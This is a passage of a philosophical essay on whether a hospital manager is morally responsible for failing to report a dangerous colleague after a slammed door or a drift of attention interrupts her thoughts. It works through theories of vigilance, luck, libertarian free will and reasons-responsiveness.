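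By this standard, the manager is at fault if her attention drifts by itself. Unlike Faye, she had the crucial information in mind a minute earlier, and keeping patients safe is part of her job. It is less clear whether she is at fault if the slamming door interrupts her. Murray and Vargas allow that a demand becomes unreasonable when circumstances contain "systematic, competence-defeating features". Their examples are a good navigator who thinks he is in Brussels when he is in Amsterdam, and one who is forced at gunpoint to lead the group down a blind alley. Either might happen only once in a lifetime, so "systematic" cannot just mean "repeated". But both defeat the navigator's skill the whole time he is navigating, whereas the slam interrupts the manager for a second or two and then leaves her skill intact.

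Murray similarly distinguishes distractions that excuse forgetting from those that don't. A man who forgets to buy milk because he learned that day of his father's death has an excuse, since the news overwhelmed his capacity to keep track of anything else. A man who forgets because he was thinking about a paper lacks that excuse. The slammed door seems much more like the paper, though doors slamming all afternoon might be different. Murray predicted that people would accept excuses according to how much the situation strains vigilance, and he noted that nobody had tested this. Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's finding fits the prediction, but it concerns cognitive impairment rather than temporary strain.

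Vigilance can support responsibility only if attention follows a person's aims fairly well, and there is evidence that it also follows less relevant things. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2025) studied how people picture a maze while planning a route through it. Adding a spotlight of attention to a model in which people represent the parts worth representing made it better at predicting their mental pictures. People's pictures came closer to the ideal when the useful parts of the maze lay together on one side, so what they kept in mind depended partly on where things were. A vigilance theorist can accept this, since a capacity can be reliable enough to justify a demand without working equally well everywhere. But having the capacity doesn't guarantee that a given lapse was easy to avoid.

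### What a lapse expresses

Other philosophers base responsibility for a lapse on what it reveals about the person. Schmitt (2011), in *Mental Agency and Attributionist (or “Real Self”) Accounts of Moral Responsibility*, describes attributionism as the view that a person is responsible for whatever expresses her judgments, values or attitudes. Angela Smith, one of its best-known defenders, applies it to what people notice and forget. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday may show that the friend matters less to him than he claims. George Sher similarly asks whether a person's failure to notice something arose from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

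The view is most convincing when lapses form a pattern. In *Mnemonic agency?*, Trakas imagines an employer considering a promotion who forgets both the mistakes of the male candidate he favours by default and the accomplishments of women and Black employees. He doesn't distort anything on purpose, but his errors all favour that candidate, which is evidence of what he values. A single lapse is much weaker evidence. Murray objects to Smith that the man who forgets the milk may respect his partner and take promises seriously. He has simply made a mistake, yet he still seems to be at fault.

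On an attributionist view, the manager's responsibility depends on why her attention moved. If it drifted to the awkward scene because she habitually puts her own comfort first, the drift expresses something about her. If it moved because of a random fluctuation, it expresses very little. The slamming door is an intermediate case. Nothing about her made the door slam, but her thoughts then turned to her colleague's face because she dreads confrontation. Her silence therefore expresses something about her, though not her concern for the patients.

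### Whether she could have remembered

In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* (2017), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless trace responsibility for a lapse to an earlier opportunity to avoid it. As Clarke explains their view, a responsible person needs an "interference-free" ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which means that she has the necessary skills and knowledge and nothing actually prevents her from using them. A man who is unaware that he is failing to keep a promise has no opportunity to keep it at that moment, however good his memory is in general, but he may have had one earlier. In Nelkin and Rickless's version of the case, Randy notices his mind starting to wander and knows that he may forget his errand, yet he does not take the simple step of setting an alarm on his phone. He can be responsible without having decided to run the risk, as long as he was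 aware of it.

If this account extends to the manager's decision, it may treat the two versions differently. When her attention drifts, she may notice that she is dwelling on the scene, know that she tends to avoid confrontation, and have time to write down why she meant to report. She gets no such warning before a door slams. But if she never notices the drift, she has no earlier opportunity to prepare in that version either, and the account would excuse her in both unless something alerted her after the shift.

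Clarke thinks unnoticed drift is far more common. The knowledge that daydreaming leads to forgetting can fail to come to mind, just as the intention to buy milk can, so Nelkin and Rickless would have to excuse many people whom almost everyone blames. He also denies that a distracted person is unable to remember. An incentive or a suggestion may cause someone not to do something without making her unable to do it, and he sees no reason to treat distraction differently.

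Clarke's argument relies on a distinction between general and specific ability. The guitarist Richard Thompson has a general ability to play, but no specific ability to play when no guitar is in reach. Clarke holds that people who forget something commonly have the specific ability to remember it at the time. Lacking something necessary for an act does not always remove the ability to do it. A person can change a light bulb in the next minute without a ladder already under it, if there is one leaning against a nearby wall. The manager cannot weigh the danger to patients unless she thinks of it, but the thought was in her mind a minute ago, so it is within her reach much as the ladder is within the other person's.

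One could object that this shows only how she generally performs, not whether she could have recovered the thought on this occasion. Clarke replies that we have the same sort of evidence for any ability that someone fails to use. If a person has a good record in similar situations, and no exhaustion, extreme stress or grave emergency explains the failure, we can usually conclude that they could have spoken up or stopped the car. This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts unused abilities to act but rejects unused abilities to remember. It will not persuade someone who thinks that determinism rules out ever doing otherwise.

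Sher requires less for responsibility than either side does. According to Clarke, Sher holds that a person with a general capacity to recognise reasons can be responsible even if she was incapable of recognising them in her particular situation. On that view, the manager might be to blame even if the slam had made it impossible for her to think of the patients for several minutes. Clarke rejects this view, and it does seem hard to blame her for not thinking of them during those minutes.

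### A faulty map as ignorance

Priority maps are sometimes wrong by a person's own standards. Randy's map ranked thoughts about omissions above thoughts about bourbon, when his aims made the bourbon more important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a position on which he therefore acted in ignorance and may be excused, unless the ignorance was his own fault. To show what counts as fault, the entry describes two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood. One skipped the chart check to get to a golf appointment on time. The other checked the chart, but the laboratory had made a rare error.

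In the case of the door, the manager resembles the second doctor in that her error did not begin with neglect. When her attention drifts, the resemblance depends on whether she let it drift. But she differs from the second doctor in her ability to correct the error. That doctor could have thought about the chart all day without discovering the patient's real blood type, whereas the manager already knows that the patients are in danger.

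Blameless ignorance also may not always be an excuse. Clarke argues in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* that someone can be to blame for a wrong she did in ignorance even if she is not to blame for the ignorance. The excuse would also apply very widely, because maps of this kind are bound to be inaccurate fairly often. Some philosophers accept that people are blameworthy much less often than is usually thought. Clarke replies in *Ignorance, Revision, and Common Sense* that they have not shown that ordinary beliefs about people's psychological abilities are mistaken.

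In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada draws a broader conclusion from a similar picture of the mind. A reinforcement learner learns from experience which actions bring it reward, but something else, such as biology, must first fix what counts as reward, and learning cannot change that. A learner that starts with bad aims can do good only by accident or in ignorance. Sripada concludes that no agent built this way is truly responsible, and he leaves open whether humans are built this way. If they are, the manager is excused whether or not the door slams. But the argument does not explain what went wrong in her case, because her aims were good and she failed to act on them.

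### Recovering the thought

If the manager could have brought the patients back to mind, the door explains how her lapse began but not why it lasted. Levine, in *effortful attention and moral responsibility*, suggests that people are responsible for the attention they go on giving to something, though not for their first, involuntary response. This fits the psychological account in Sripada's *The atoms of self-control*, which treats the moment when a salient object grabs someone's attention as a brief pulse that she can regulate through mental actions. So although the jolt from the door was not the manager's doing, the minutes she spent on the awkward scene were, and so are the minutes that follow a drift.

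The door may even leave her with less of an excuse, because she hears it, knows it has interrupted her, and can ask herself where she was. A drifting mind gives no such signal, and neither would a random fluctuation or a silent device acting on her brain. An outside interruption can therefore be easier to recover from than one that starts in her own mind.

Neil Levy doubts that others can demand this kind of recovery. He discusses Ann, a driver who misses a stop sign because her attention has wandered. Levy thinks it reasonable to expect someone to do something only if she can do it by a rational procedure, and Ann could not have reasoned her way to refocusing on the road unless it had first occurred to her that her attention needed directing. Clarke answers with Bob, who remembers the milk on his way home. Bob did not reason his way to remembering, yet he can deserve credit for bringing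 the milk, so responsibility cannot require such reasoning. The manager is better placed than Ann in any case, because she is already asking herself whether to report her colleague, and asking what reasons favour reporting is an ordinary step in answering that question.

She needs time to take that step, and unlike the participants in the gaze experiments, she has the rest of the afternoon. If her director had been standing at her desk waiting for a yes or no when the door slammed, she would have had a better excuse for her answer, but not for failing to correct it an hour later.

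## Whether chance in deliberation reduces control

In one version of the manager's story, a random fluctuation in her brain, rather than a slamming door, turns her thoughts from the patients to the awkward scene. If chance of this kind always reduced control, libertarians about free will would have a serious problem, because they think people can be responsible only if earlier events do not determine all of their actions. On their view, chance has to enter somewhere in the processes that lead to action, and they must find a place where it does not turn the action into an accident.

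A familiar argument holds that every event is either determined or random, and that nobody is responsible for what happens at random, so nobody is responsible for an undetermined action. David Wiggins objected that "random" can mean either undetermined or pointless, and an undetermined event need not be pointless. A decision might have no determining cause and still make sense in light of the person's reasons.

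### Chance in what comes to mind

Wiggins said little about how this might work. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), Dennett, who was not a libertarian, considered on libertarians' behalf where chance might enter. It could affect the last details of an action. If a shopper who wants tomato soup faces hundreds of identical cans, a random event in her nervous system might determine which one she takes. That would be harmless but useless to libertarians, who want her to be free in choosing between buying the soup and stealing it. Chance could also operate after she has reached a verdict, but Dennett thought it would be insane to hope for that. He therefore placed it earlier, where it would affect which considerations come to mind.

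His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations and, based on them, phones Swarthmore to accept. Afterwards she thinks of a seventh, which she realises would have made her choose Chicago. Perhaps nothing determined whether she would think of it in time. Even so, whichever job she took, she would have taken it for reasons she could give.

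Dennett recommended this model partly for reasons unrelated to free will. People decide under time pressure and cannot review everything they believe, so a partly random search, followed by an intelligent test of the results, may be an efficient way to decide. He also thought the model gave people a better claim to authorship of their decisions. Proving a theorem in geometry earns a person a kind of credit that doing long division correctly does not, and Dennett thought difficult moral decisions were more like the proof.

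Alfred Mele developed the idea more fully in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* and called it modest libertarianism. He offered it to libertarians without endorsing it, according to Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism*, because he is agnostic about whether responsibility and determinism are compatible. In this version, the agent's judgment about what is best may determine her decision, and her decision may determine what she does. Chance is needed only earlier in the process, and only over a limited range of thoughts. Mele imagines a deliberator whose directly relevant beliefs and desires are certain to come to mind, while some indirectly relevant ones may or may not.

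### A decision with four considerations

Suppose nothing interrupts the manager as she decides whether to report her colleague, and four considerations are relevant. Their weights are invented, and positive numbers favour a report.

- The colleague could harm patients: +6
- A report would lead to an awkward scene: −4
- The colleague might lose his job: −3
- The hospital retrained the last pharmacist whom somebody reported, and kept him on: +3

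The first three are certain to occur to her. The fourth is a memory with a 50% chance of surfacing before she decides. She adds up whatever has occurred to her, judges the side with more weight to be better, and acts on that judgment. Chance affects only whether the memory surfaces. If it does, the total is +2 and she reports him, and if it doesn't, the total is −1 and she stays silent.

She controls how she evaluates the memory, though not whether it surfaces. She might reflect that the earlier pharmacist's mistake was much less serious and cut the memory's weight from 3 to 0.5, in which case she would stay silent. She can also keep looking for considerations. If each search has an independent 50% chance of turning up the memory, two searches will turn it up 75% of the time and three 87.5%. Her values matter too, since she would have reported him with or without the memory if she had given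 the danger to patients a weight of 8. Dennett pointed out that a moral education could also change the odds, making some considerations more likely to occur to a person without guaranteeing that they will.

In an otherwise identical deterministic version of the example, the manager's memory surfaces only if she ate a proper breakfast. She has no more control over breakfast's effect on her memory than over a chance event in her brain. This comparison is the core of Mele's argument that control survives. Nobody controls every thought that occurs to them while they deliberate, whether or not the world is deterministic. Compatibilists who think people can be responsible despite this cannot consistently object when the thoughts arrive by chance. In a passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, Mele adds that such thoughts are "nothing more than input to deliberation", which the agent can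 assess and reject before she decides.

The argument does not fully cover the fluctuation in the original story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* explains that Mele confines chance to beliefs whose coming to mind the agent would not control even if determinism were true. But the danger to patients is directly relevant, and the manager was thinking about it a minute ago and can probably recall it. A fluctuation that kept the thought out of her mind until she had to answer would reduce her control. A determined event that kept it out would reduce her control just as much, so the loss would come from the missing thought, not from chance itself.

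### Openness without extra control

Randolph Clarke complains that theories like Mele's add no "positive" power of control. They place the control that compatibilists describe in an undetermined setting, so the manager with the chance memory can do nothing that her deterministic counterpart cannot. Mele replies that his explicit strategy was to add openness where it would not reduce control. Until the memory surfaces or the time for it passes, the manager may still decide either way, and nothing outside her guarantees what she will do. Mele calls this ultimate control. An agent has it over a decision only if there was no earlier time at which conditions wholly external to her were enough to bring the decision about.

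This kind of openness may still disappoint a libertarian, because the agent has so little control over how it is resolved. Information Philosopher's discussion of Robert Kane's views gives the example of Mike, who does not fully control which chance images and thoughts enter his mind: "They simply come as they please."

Modest libertarians may also have no reason left to be incompatibilists. Incompatibilists often argue that determined actions are not up to anyone. They rely on the principle that if it is not up to someone whether an event occurs, and not up to her whether she will act in a certain way if it does, then acting in that way is not up to her. But it is not up to the manager whether the memory surfaces, and once it does, her judgment and decision follow from it as surely as they would in a deterministic world. If the principle is true, her report is not up to her either. The Stanford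 Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that theorists who place chance early apparently have to reject the principle, which leaves their incompatibilism in need of some other support. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, Clarke similarly finds such accounts defective because they leave the agent no room to make a difference.

Dennett conceded that his model might not need real chance. A computer's random number generator is a deterministic process whose output has no pattern, and a generator of considerations could work in the same way. He doubted that even a complete map of the brain's deliberations would reveal whether people have a deterministic generator or one that involves real chance. For the same reason, the noise in the model of snack choices is not evidence of real chance.

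### Chance at the moment of choice

Many libertarians want the decision itself to be undetermined. In the case Kane describes most fully, a person, like the manager, is torn between what she believes she ought to do and what she wants for herself, and makes an effort of will to resist temptation. The strength of the effort is indeterminate, much as a particle may have no definite position and momentum, so nothing determines whether the effort will succeed. Kane holds that whichever way she chooses, she does so for a reason of her own and nobody compels her.

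The luck objection is aimed at views like this. In Mele's example, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and a gambler offers him fifty dollars to delay the toss until 12:02. Bob judges it best to keep his word, but at noon he decides to cheat. If nothing determined that decision, there is a possible world with the same laws of nature and the same history up to noon in which Bob decides to toss the coin at once. The two Bobs were alike in every respect before noon, so nothing about him before then can explain the difference, and his decision to cheat looks like luck. Mele asks whether the decision is any more up to Bob than a number is up to a random number generator that could produce either 7 or 11.

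One reply is that Bob's reasons explain whichever decision he makes. His desire for the money raised the probability of cheating and then caused it, and in the other world his desire to keep his word did the same for the honest toss. Kane compares such a decision to a man's successful attempt to smash a glass tabletop. The man may well be responsible for breaking it even if his success was undetermined, because he was trying to break it. To cover the case in which temptation wins, Kane later proposed that a torn person makes two efforts at once, one towards each choice. It is hard to see how making both efforts could be rational. Critics add that succeeding at something makes a person responsible only if she made the effort freely, and that this freedom is what Kane needs to explain.

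Mele thinks the problem can be solved by looking at the agent's past. People shape the odds of their later choices through their earlier conduct, and their responsibility builds up from small beginnings. A young boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves a little credit, even though until that moment there was some chance that he would snatch it.

Luck remains even if chance enters earlier in deliberation. Two managers could be exactly alike until the memory surfaces in only one of them, and that difference is also luck. But each manager then does what she judges best given the considerations she has, and each could have searched for more before deciding. Bob acts against his own judgment, and he does not deliberate further between the chance event and his decision. If chance has to enter somewhere, it reduces control less when it enters earlier.

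Pereboom argues in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* that libertarians like Kane face a deeper difficulty than luck. Suppose the manager's moral reasons for reporting and her self-interested reasons for silence are equally strong, so that she is as likely to report as to stay silent. Her beliefs and desires will cause whichever decision she makes, but they do not settle which one it will be. On the theories Pereboom has in mind, only events are causes, so nothing else can settle it. The agent disappears where we would expect her to settle the decision, and she therefore lacks the control that basic desert requires. Other libertarians avoid this objection by holding that the agent herself causes the decision, and that this is more than events in her causing it.

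Clarke, in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*, answers that the manager settles the matter by deciding. Nothing settled it beforehand, the decision is enough to settle it, and the decision is hers. Mark Balaguer gives a similar answer about Ralph, who is evenly torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York. If God replayed the moment a hundred times, Ralph would choose each option about fifty times, but he would be the one choosing every time.

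Pereboom responds that Clarke is using "settle" in another sense. By settling, Pereboom means determining which action occurs and making the difference as to which one does. When a decision occurs, it becomes true that it occurred, but this does not show that anyone controlled which decision it was. Clarke's answer shows that an agent is acting, but it does not meet Pereboom's complaint, because it does not explain how she controls which of two equally likely decisions she makes.

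The complaint has much less force against modest libertarianism. Pereboom allows that, even in a deterministic world, a person can settle whether an action occurs if her reasons cause it and their absence would not have caused it. The manager who remembers the retrained pharmacist seems to meet that condition. She settles whether to report her colleague, although she did not settle whether the memory would be among her reasons.

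### Luck in a deterministic world

Neil Levy and Pérez de Calleja argue that compatibilists also have a luck problem. In a deterministic world, an agent could not have decided differently given exactly the same past, but might have done so given a trivially different past, even with the same character and reasons.

Mele illustrates the claim with two deterministic worlds. In one, Bob decides to cheat. In the other, the wind is slightly stronger just before noon, and he smells food cooking nearby. The smell slightly lifts his mood and strengthens his desire not to cheat people, and he tosses the coin on time. Mele took the idea from a 1997 experiment by Robert Baron, in which people in a shopping mall were more likely to pick up a stranger's pen or give change for a dollar when they could smell something pleasant, such as baking cookies. They did not regard the smell as a reason to help. Mele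 calls this kind of influence a peripheral scale tipper.

The slammed door looks like another case of such luck. Levy's list of its sources includes wandering attention and chance features of the surroundings, so it covers the slam. Pérez de Calleja's version may not cover it, because she compares only worlds in which the agent's deliberation is the same, and the slam changes the manager's deliberation.

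According to Mele, both problems cast doubt on the agent's control at or very near the time of action. But in the libertarian case the two worlds are identical until Bob decides, while in the compatibilist case something, however trivial, explains why he decides differently. The libertarian problem is also more serious. Typical libertarians require that a basic free action could have failed to occur given the same past and laws, so the luck problem arises for every such action, and if it has no solution, libertarianism is false. No compatibilist requires that a free action depend on a passing smell. A convincing case of this kind would refute one compatibilist's list of sufficient conditions for free action, and that list might be repairable.

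Stamatiou (2022) argues in *Freedom in Uncertainty* that because everyone decides with limited information, it may be a matter of luck whether someone decides in line with her own motivation. He thinks this threatens most theories of responsibility, whether or not determinism is true.

Mele's comparison defends compatibilism in general, but it does not show that the manager is responsible when the door slams. A compatibilist still needs to explain how she can have enough control when a draught makes the difference. Mele suggests part of an explanation when he asks whether people can shape their own scale tippers, for instance by often resisting temptation or often giving in to it. If they can, a manager who has avoided difficult conversations for years may have made herself more likely to think about awkwardness after an interruption, and she would then be partly responsible for the slam's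 effect on her.

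## Whether a disturbed decision process still responds to reasons

A compatibilist who holds the manager responsible even when a draught makes the difference has to explain what her control consists in. *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, gives one of the most influential accounts. On their view, a person has the control that responsibility requires if her action comes from a process that is her own and that can respond to different reasons with a different action. A slammed door would then undermine the manager's control only if it left her with a process that no longer responds to reasons.

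### Guidance control

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes two kinds of control. An agent has regulative control if she really could have chosen and acted differently. She can have guidance control even without alternatives, as long as her action comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning.

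Fischer thinks guidance control is enough for responsibility, largely because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose someone has hidden a device in the manager's office that monitors her brain for any sign that she is about to report her colleague. If the device detected one, it would take over and make her stay silent. It never does, because she decides on her own to stay silent. She could not have reported him, but it is hard to see how a device that never intervened could excuse her. Fischer concedes that such examples make his view plausible but don't prove it.

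The examples also show why Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed when they test it. With the hidden device in place, the manager would stay silent however strong her reasons to report, but only because the device would replace her reasoning. Testing her reasoning means setting the device aside and asking what the same process would have produced if her reasons had been different. The reasons have to vary because responsiveness is a disposition, like solubility. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and what would happen to it in water is a fact about the sugar as it is now. Similarly, how the manager's process would have responded to other reasons is a fact about the process she actually used, whether or not she could have brought any of those situations about.

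### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a moderately responsive mechanism must be both receptive and reactive to reasons. Receptivity requires possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has, and recognises, sufficient reason to act differently. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. If he would recognise that $5 million was too much to pay but not that $6 million was, and had no explanation for the difference, his mechanism would fail the receptivity condition.

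Reactivity concerns acting on the reasons one recognises, and here Fischer and Ravizza require much less. They require only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts differently for that reason. They think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. The low requirement has some appeal, because people who fully recognise what they ought to do but fail to do it are among the clearest candidates for blame.

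Mele argues that Fischer and Ravizza's condition is too weak. His character Fred is so agoraphobic that he has not left his house in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would have gone out if the house had been on fire, so he meets the condition. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible for staying at home but would not blame him for it. On their view, a responsible person is a candidate for praise or blame but may deserve neither. Fischer later said that he could accept a stricter condition, under which responding to something as extreme as a fire might not count. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* defends the general approach but argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza claim.

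The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child comes to believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly resent or praise her for them. Ownership therefore depends on a person's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares such properties to being a sunburn, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it.

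The manager presumably took responsibility for her practical reasoning long before the door slammed. Fischer and Ravizza do not require her to know how it works or where all its inputs come from, so being unaware of how the noise affected her does not make it any less hers.

### Six versions of the manager's choice

We can apply the test by imagining six situations in which the manager has weaker or stronger reasons to report her colleague. Reporting him would be equally awkward in all six, and if the door slams, it slams at the same point in her deliberation.

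| What the colleague did | Without the slam | With the slam |
|---|---|---|
| He put a box on the wrong shelf and then moved it back | Silent | Silent |
| He got the dose of a harmless vitamin slightly wrong | Silent | Silent |
| He made a dangerous dosing error (the original case) | Reports | Silent |
| He made the same dangerous error twice | Reports | Reports |
| His error put a patient in intensive care | Reports | Reports |
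| He is about to give a patient a fatal dose | Reports | Reports |

The answers are invented, but they fit the snack experiments, in which a shift of attention had less effect the more the options differed in value. When a patient is about to receive a fatal dose, a slammed door may distract the manager for a moment, but she will soon turn her attention back to the danger.

The slam changes one of the six answers. With or without it, she stays silent about trivial mistakes and reports grave ones. The slam only slightly raises the level of danger at which she starts to report. Anyone can understand that pattern. She also satisfies the reactivity condition in each of the last three rows, where she recognises a sufficient reason to report and acts on it.

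Her wrong response in the original case does not count against her control. People who do wrong have usually failed to act on a sufficient reason, so a test that required them to respond correctly in the actual situation would excuse almost all of them.

A different disturbance could damage the pattern itself. After a brain injury, for example, the manager might report a repeated error and an imminent fatal dose but not an error that had put someone in intensive care, and be unable to explain the exception. She would then resemble the man who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. If the injury left her silent in all six situations, her behavior would be consistent, but she would no longer be responding to danger.

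### Which process to test

Which columns of the table are relevant depends on how one describes the process that produced her silence. If it was practical reasoning, both columns are relevant and she passes. If it was practical reasoning interrupted by a slam, only the right-hand column is relevant, but she still passes because of the last three rows.

A narrower description gives a different result. Suppose we describe the process as practical reasoning in which the thought of the patients drops out and does not return before the decision. This process cannot respond to danger to patients, however great, because if the thought came back, a different process would be at work. She might still respond to other reasons, such as a rule that the hospital dismisses anyone who conceals an error. So she might technically satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's conditions while being unable to respond to the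 reason that mattered most. If the description included every thought that passed through her mind, the process could hardly operate in a situation with different reasons, and by that standard nobody's process would respond to anything.

Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory of how to tell one mechanism from another. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and invite readers to judge the results. Readers may therefore suspect that they call a process "practical reasoning" when they want to hold someone responsible and something else when they don't.

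Consistency provides some protection. Suppose the slam had interrupted the manager's worries about awkwardness, and she had then reported her colleague. Most people would say her practical reasoning produced the report, so they cannot consistently say that a similar interruption replaced that reasoning when she stayed silent. Pereboom makes a related point against Fischer in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, as part of their dispute over deliberate interference. People tend to behave worse after disappointing news, and they may be more generous after good news. A compatibilist who thought every momentary influence deprived a person of her own mechanism would have to excuse a great deal of ordinary conduct.

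But someone could consistently use the narrow description for everybody. A better reason to reject that description depends on whether the disturbance changes how the process works or only the course it takes on one occasion. In the model of snack choices, certain settings are fixed for each person, such as how much less an option counts when she looks away from it. A longer look at one snack can change her choice without changing these settings. A treatment that made unattended options count for nothing would change the settings, and therefore the process. If moral deliberation is at all similar, the slam leaves the manager's process as it was. Someone could establish this without first deciding whether she was to blame.

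The narrow description identifies a process by the mistake that occurred in it. One could likewise describe a chess player who overlooks a bishop's threat as using the mechanism of playing chess without noticing the bishop. It is true that this mechanism always fails to detect bishops, but we learn nothing from that about how well she plays.

Identifying the process this way makes it harder to excuse the manager when the device fires, because a single pulse that only shifts her attention also leaves the settings alone, so she passes the test in that version too. Fischer and Ravizza might disagree. They think it fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone implants crucial inputs or uses electronics to process the inputs. The pulse implants no belief or desire, but it does electronically affect how she handles those she has. Their distinction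 does not settle whether such a slight effect makes the process a different one.

### Agents, circumstances and opportunities

Michael McKenna proposes that the agent, rather than a mechanism inside her, responds to reasons. This fits the way people ordinarily talk, since they say that the manager weighs the danger to patients. It also seems to avoid the problem of describing the mechanism. Carl Ginet made a similar suggestion to Fischer. He argued that in Frankfurt's examples one can consider the agent with the dispositions she actually had and ignore what the hidden device would have done to her.

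Fischer finds this attractive but suspects that the same problem will return, because one still has to say which facts about the agent "as she actually was" to hold fixed. When she decided, the manager was a conscientious pharmacist, but she was also distracted by thoughts of an awkward scene. If the test holds her distraction fixed, it is as narrow as before. Still, McKenna's approach makes the broader reading more natural, because a person goes through many brief states in an afternoon, and few people would treat each one as a different agent whose capacities needed a separate test.

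In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that the relevant capacities vary with circumstances, so someone may be good at recognising moral considerations in one setting and poor at it in another. He supports this partly with experiments on how situations influence behaviour. To assess the manager, we would ask whether she would recognise and act on the reason to report in a suitable proportion of situations relevantly like hers, in which an ordinary interruption occurs and she has time to resume her thoughts. If she would do so in most of them, she had the capacity even though she failed this time.

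One still has to decide which situations are relevantly similar and what proportion is suitable. Vargas can answer this without first reaching a verdict about the manager. He thinks practices of praise and blame are justified if they help people become more sensitive to moral considerations, so the standard should serve that purpose. A rule that excused everyone whom a noise had distracted would probably serve it badly, since people would have less reason to learn to pick up a lost train of thought. But this makes the boundary of responsibility depend partly on the effects of drawing it there. Someone asking whether the manager deserves blame in the basic-desert sense may feel that Vargas has answered a different question.

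In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), David Brink and Dana Nelkin base responsibility on whether a person had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. That opportunity depends on her competence to recognise what is wrong and act accordingly, and on whether her situation lets her use that competence. Someone who acts under a serious threat may be fully competent and still lack a fair opportunity.

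The manager is competent, and nobody is threatening her. Her opportunity to report also lasted much longer than the noise did, because she could have returned to the question at any time that afternoon. Brink and Nelkin's view explains why this matters, whereas a test of the process at the instant of decision can make it look irrelevant. Their view requires a judgment about how good an opportunity must be to be fair, and people may disagree about this as much as they do about mechanisms. But the judgment concerns things they can examine, such as how much time she had and what else she had to do.

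### Capacity at the moment of decision

According to all these views, the manager had a capacity that she did not use. One might object that a general capacity is no help to someone who cannot use it when she needs it, and that it is therefore unfair to blame the manager for what she did while she was not thinking about the patients.

In Todd and Tognazzini's example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise that causing Jessica or Brian pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot recognise this about you. His mechanism seems to be moderately responsive to reasons, since it responds to everyone else's pain and moderate responsiveness doesn't require responding to every reason. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

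Fischer and Ravizza could answer that such an odd blind spot makes the pattern unintelligible. But then Tony's mechanism would also fail the test when he slaps Jessica, although he can see that her pain is a reason not to. Todd and Tognazzini also consider the claim that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type, such as a reason about pain, can recognise every reason of that type. This rules out Tony as they first described him, but not someone who is blind to all reasons about pain and responsive to all others. They therefore recommend adding the condition that there must be a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it.

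The manager satisfies this condition unless one describes her mechanism very narrowly. In one possible situation, the door slams, she notices a prescription on her desk, and she thinks of the patients again. By contrast, no prompt would make Tony see your pain as a reason.

Fischer defends a similar link to the actual reason in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006). R. Jay Wallace requires only that a person have a suitable general capacity when she acts. Fischer also requires that the action come from a mechanism with the capacity to respond differently to the very incentive she faced. He grants that if determinism is true, a person who ignored that incentive could not have acted on it, given all the other circumstances. He thinks she can still be responsible, because responsibility depends on the capacity of the mechanism she used, not on her power, all things considered, to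 do otherwise.

An objector can reply that this is still too general, because the question was whether the manager could have responded then, and Fischer has pointed to a situation that was different in some way. But if "could have responded then" means could have responded with every earlier event exactly as it was, determinism rules that out for every action, and the slam makes no difference. If it means something weaker, the objector has to explain why it isn't enough that the manager had the thought a minute earlier and that nothing stopped her from recovering it. Losing a train of thought does not usually create an obstacle like the missing guitar in Clarke's example.

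In unusual cases, a small interference could prevent an agent from responding to reasons. If a pulse blocked every thought of the patients until the manager had given an irrevocable answer, she could not have used her capacity to respond to reasons in time. Her wider process of practical reasoning would still have that capacity, and she might still be responsible on Fischer's account if the mechanism is described that broadly. Holding her responsible would be a mistake, so his account needs a limit on how much of what actually happened the description can leave out. The description should include a temporary block if it lasts as long as the opportunity to decide.

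Schlosser proposes in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility* that someone is responsible for doing or failing to do something only if she was able, at the time, to exercise conscious control over it, whether or not she did. His example is a driver who causes an accident by forgetting to indicate before overtaking. The driver exercised no conscious control over the omission but may be fully responsible, because anyone who can drive can consciously decide to indicate. This inference is reasonable when nothing interferes with the driver, but it would fail if a seizure had just begun, since the driver would still know how to indicate but could not do it at that moment. The manager, by contrast, can still exercise conscious control when a door slams.

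### More and less responsibility

Fischer thinks that responsibility requires passing a threshold, while blame comes in degrees. In his reply to Pereboom, he describes responsibility as a gateway to praise and blame. How much blame a responsible person deserves depends on other factors, including how she acquired her values and how hard it was to resist what moved her. A small interference could therefore leave the manager responsible but still affect how much blame is appropriate.

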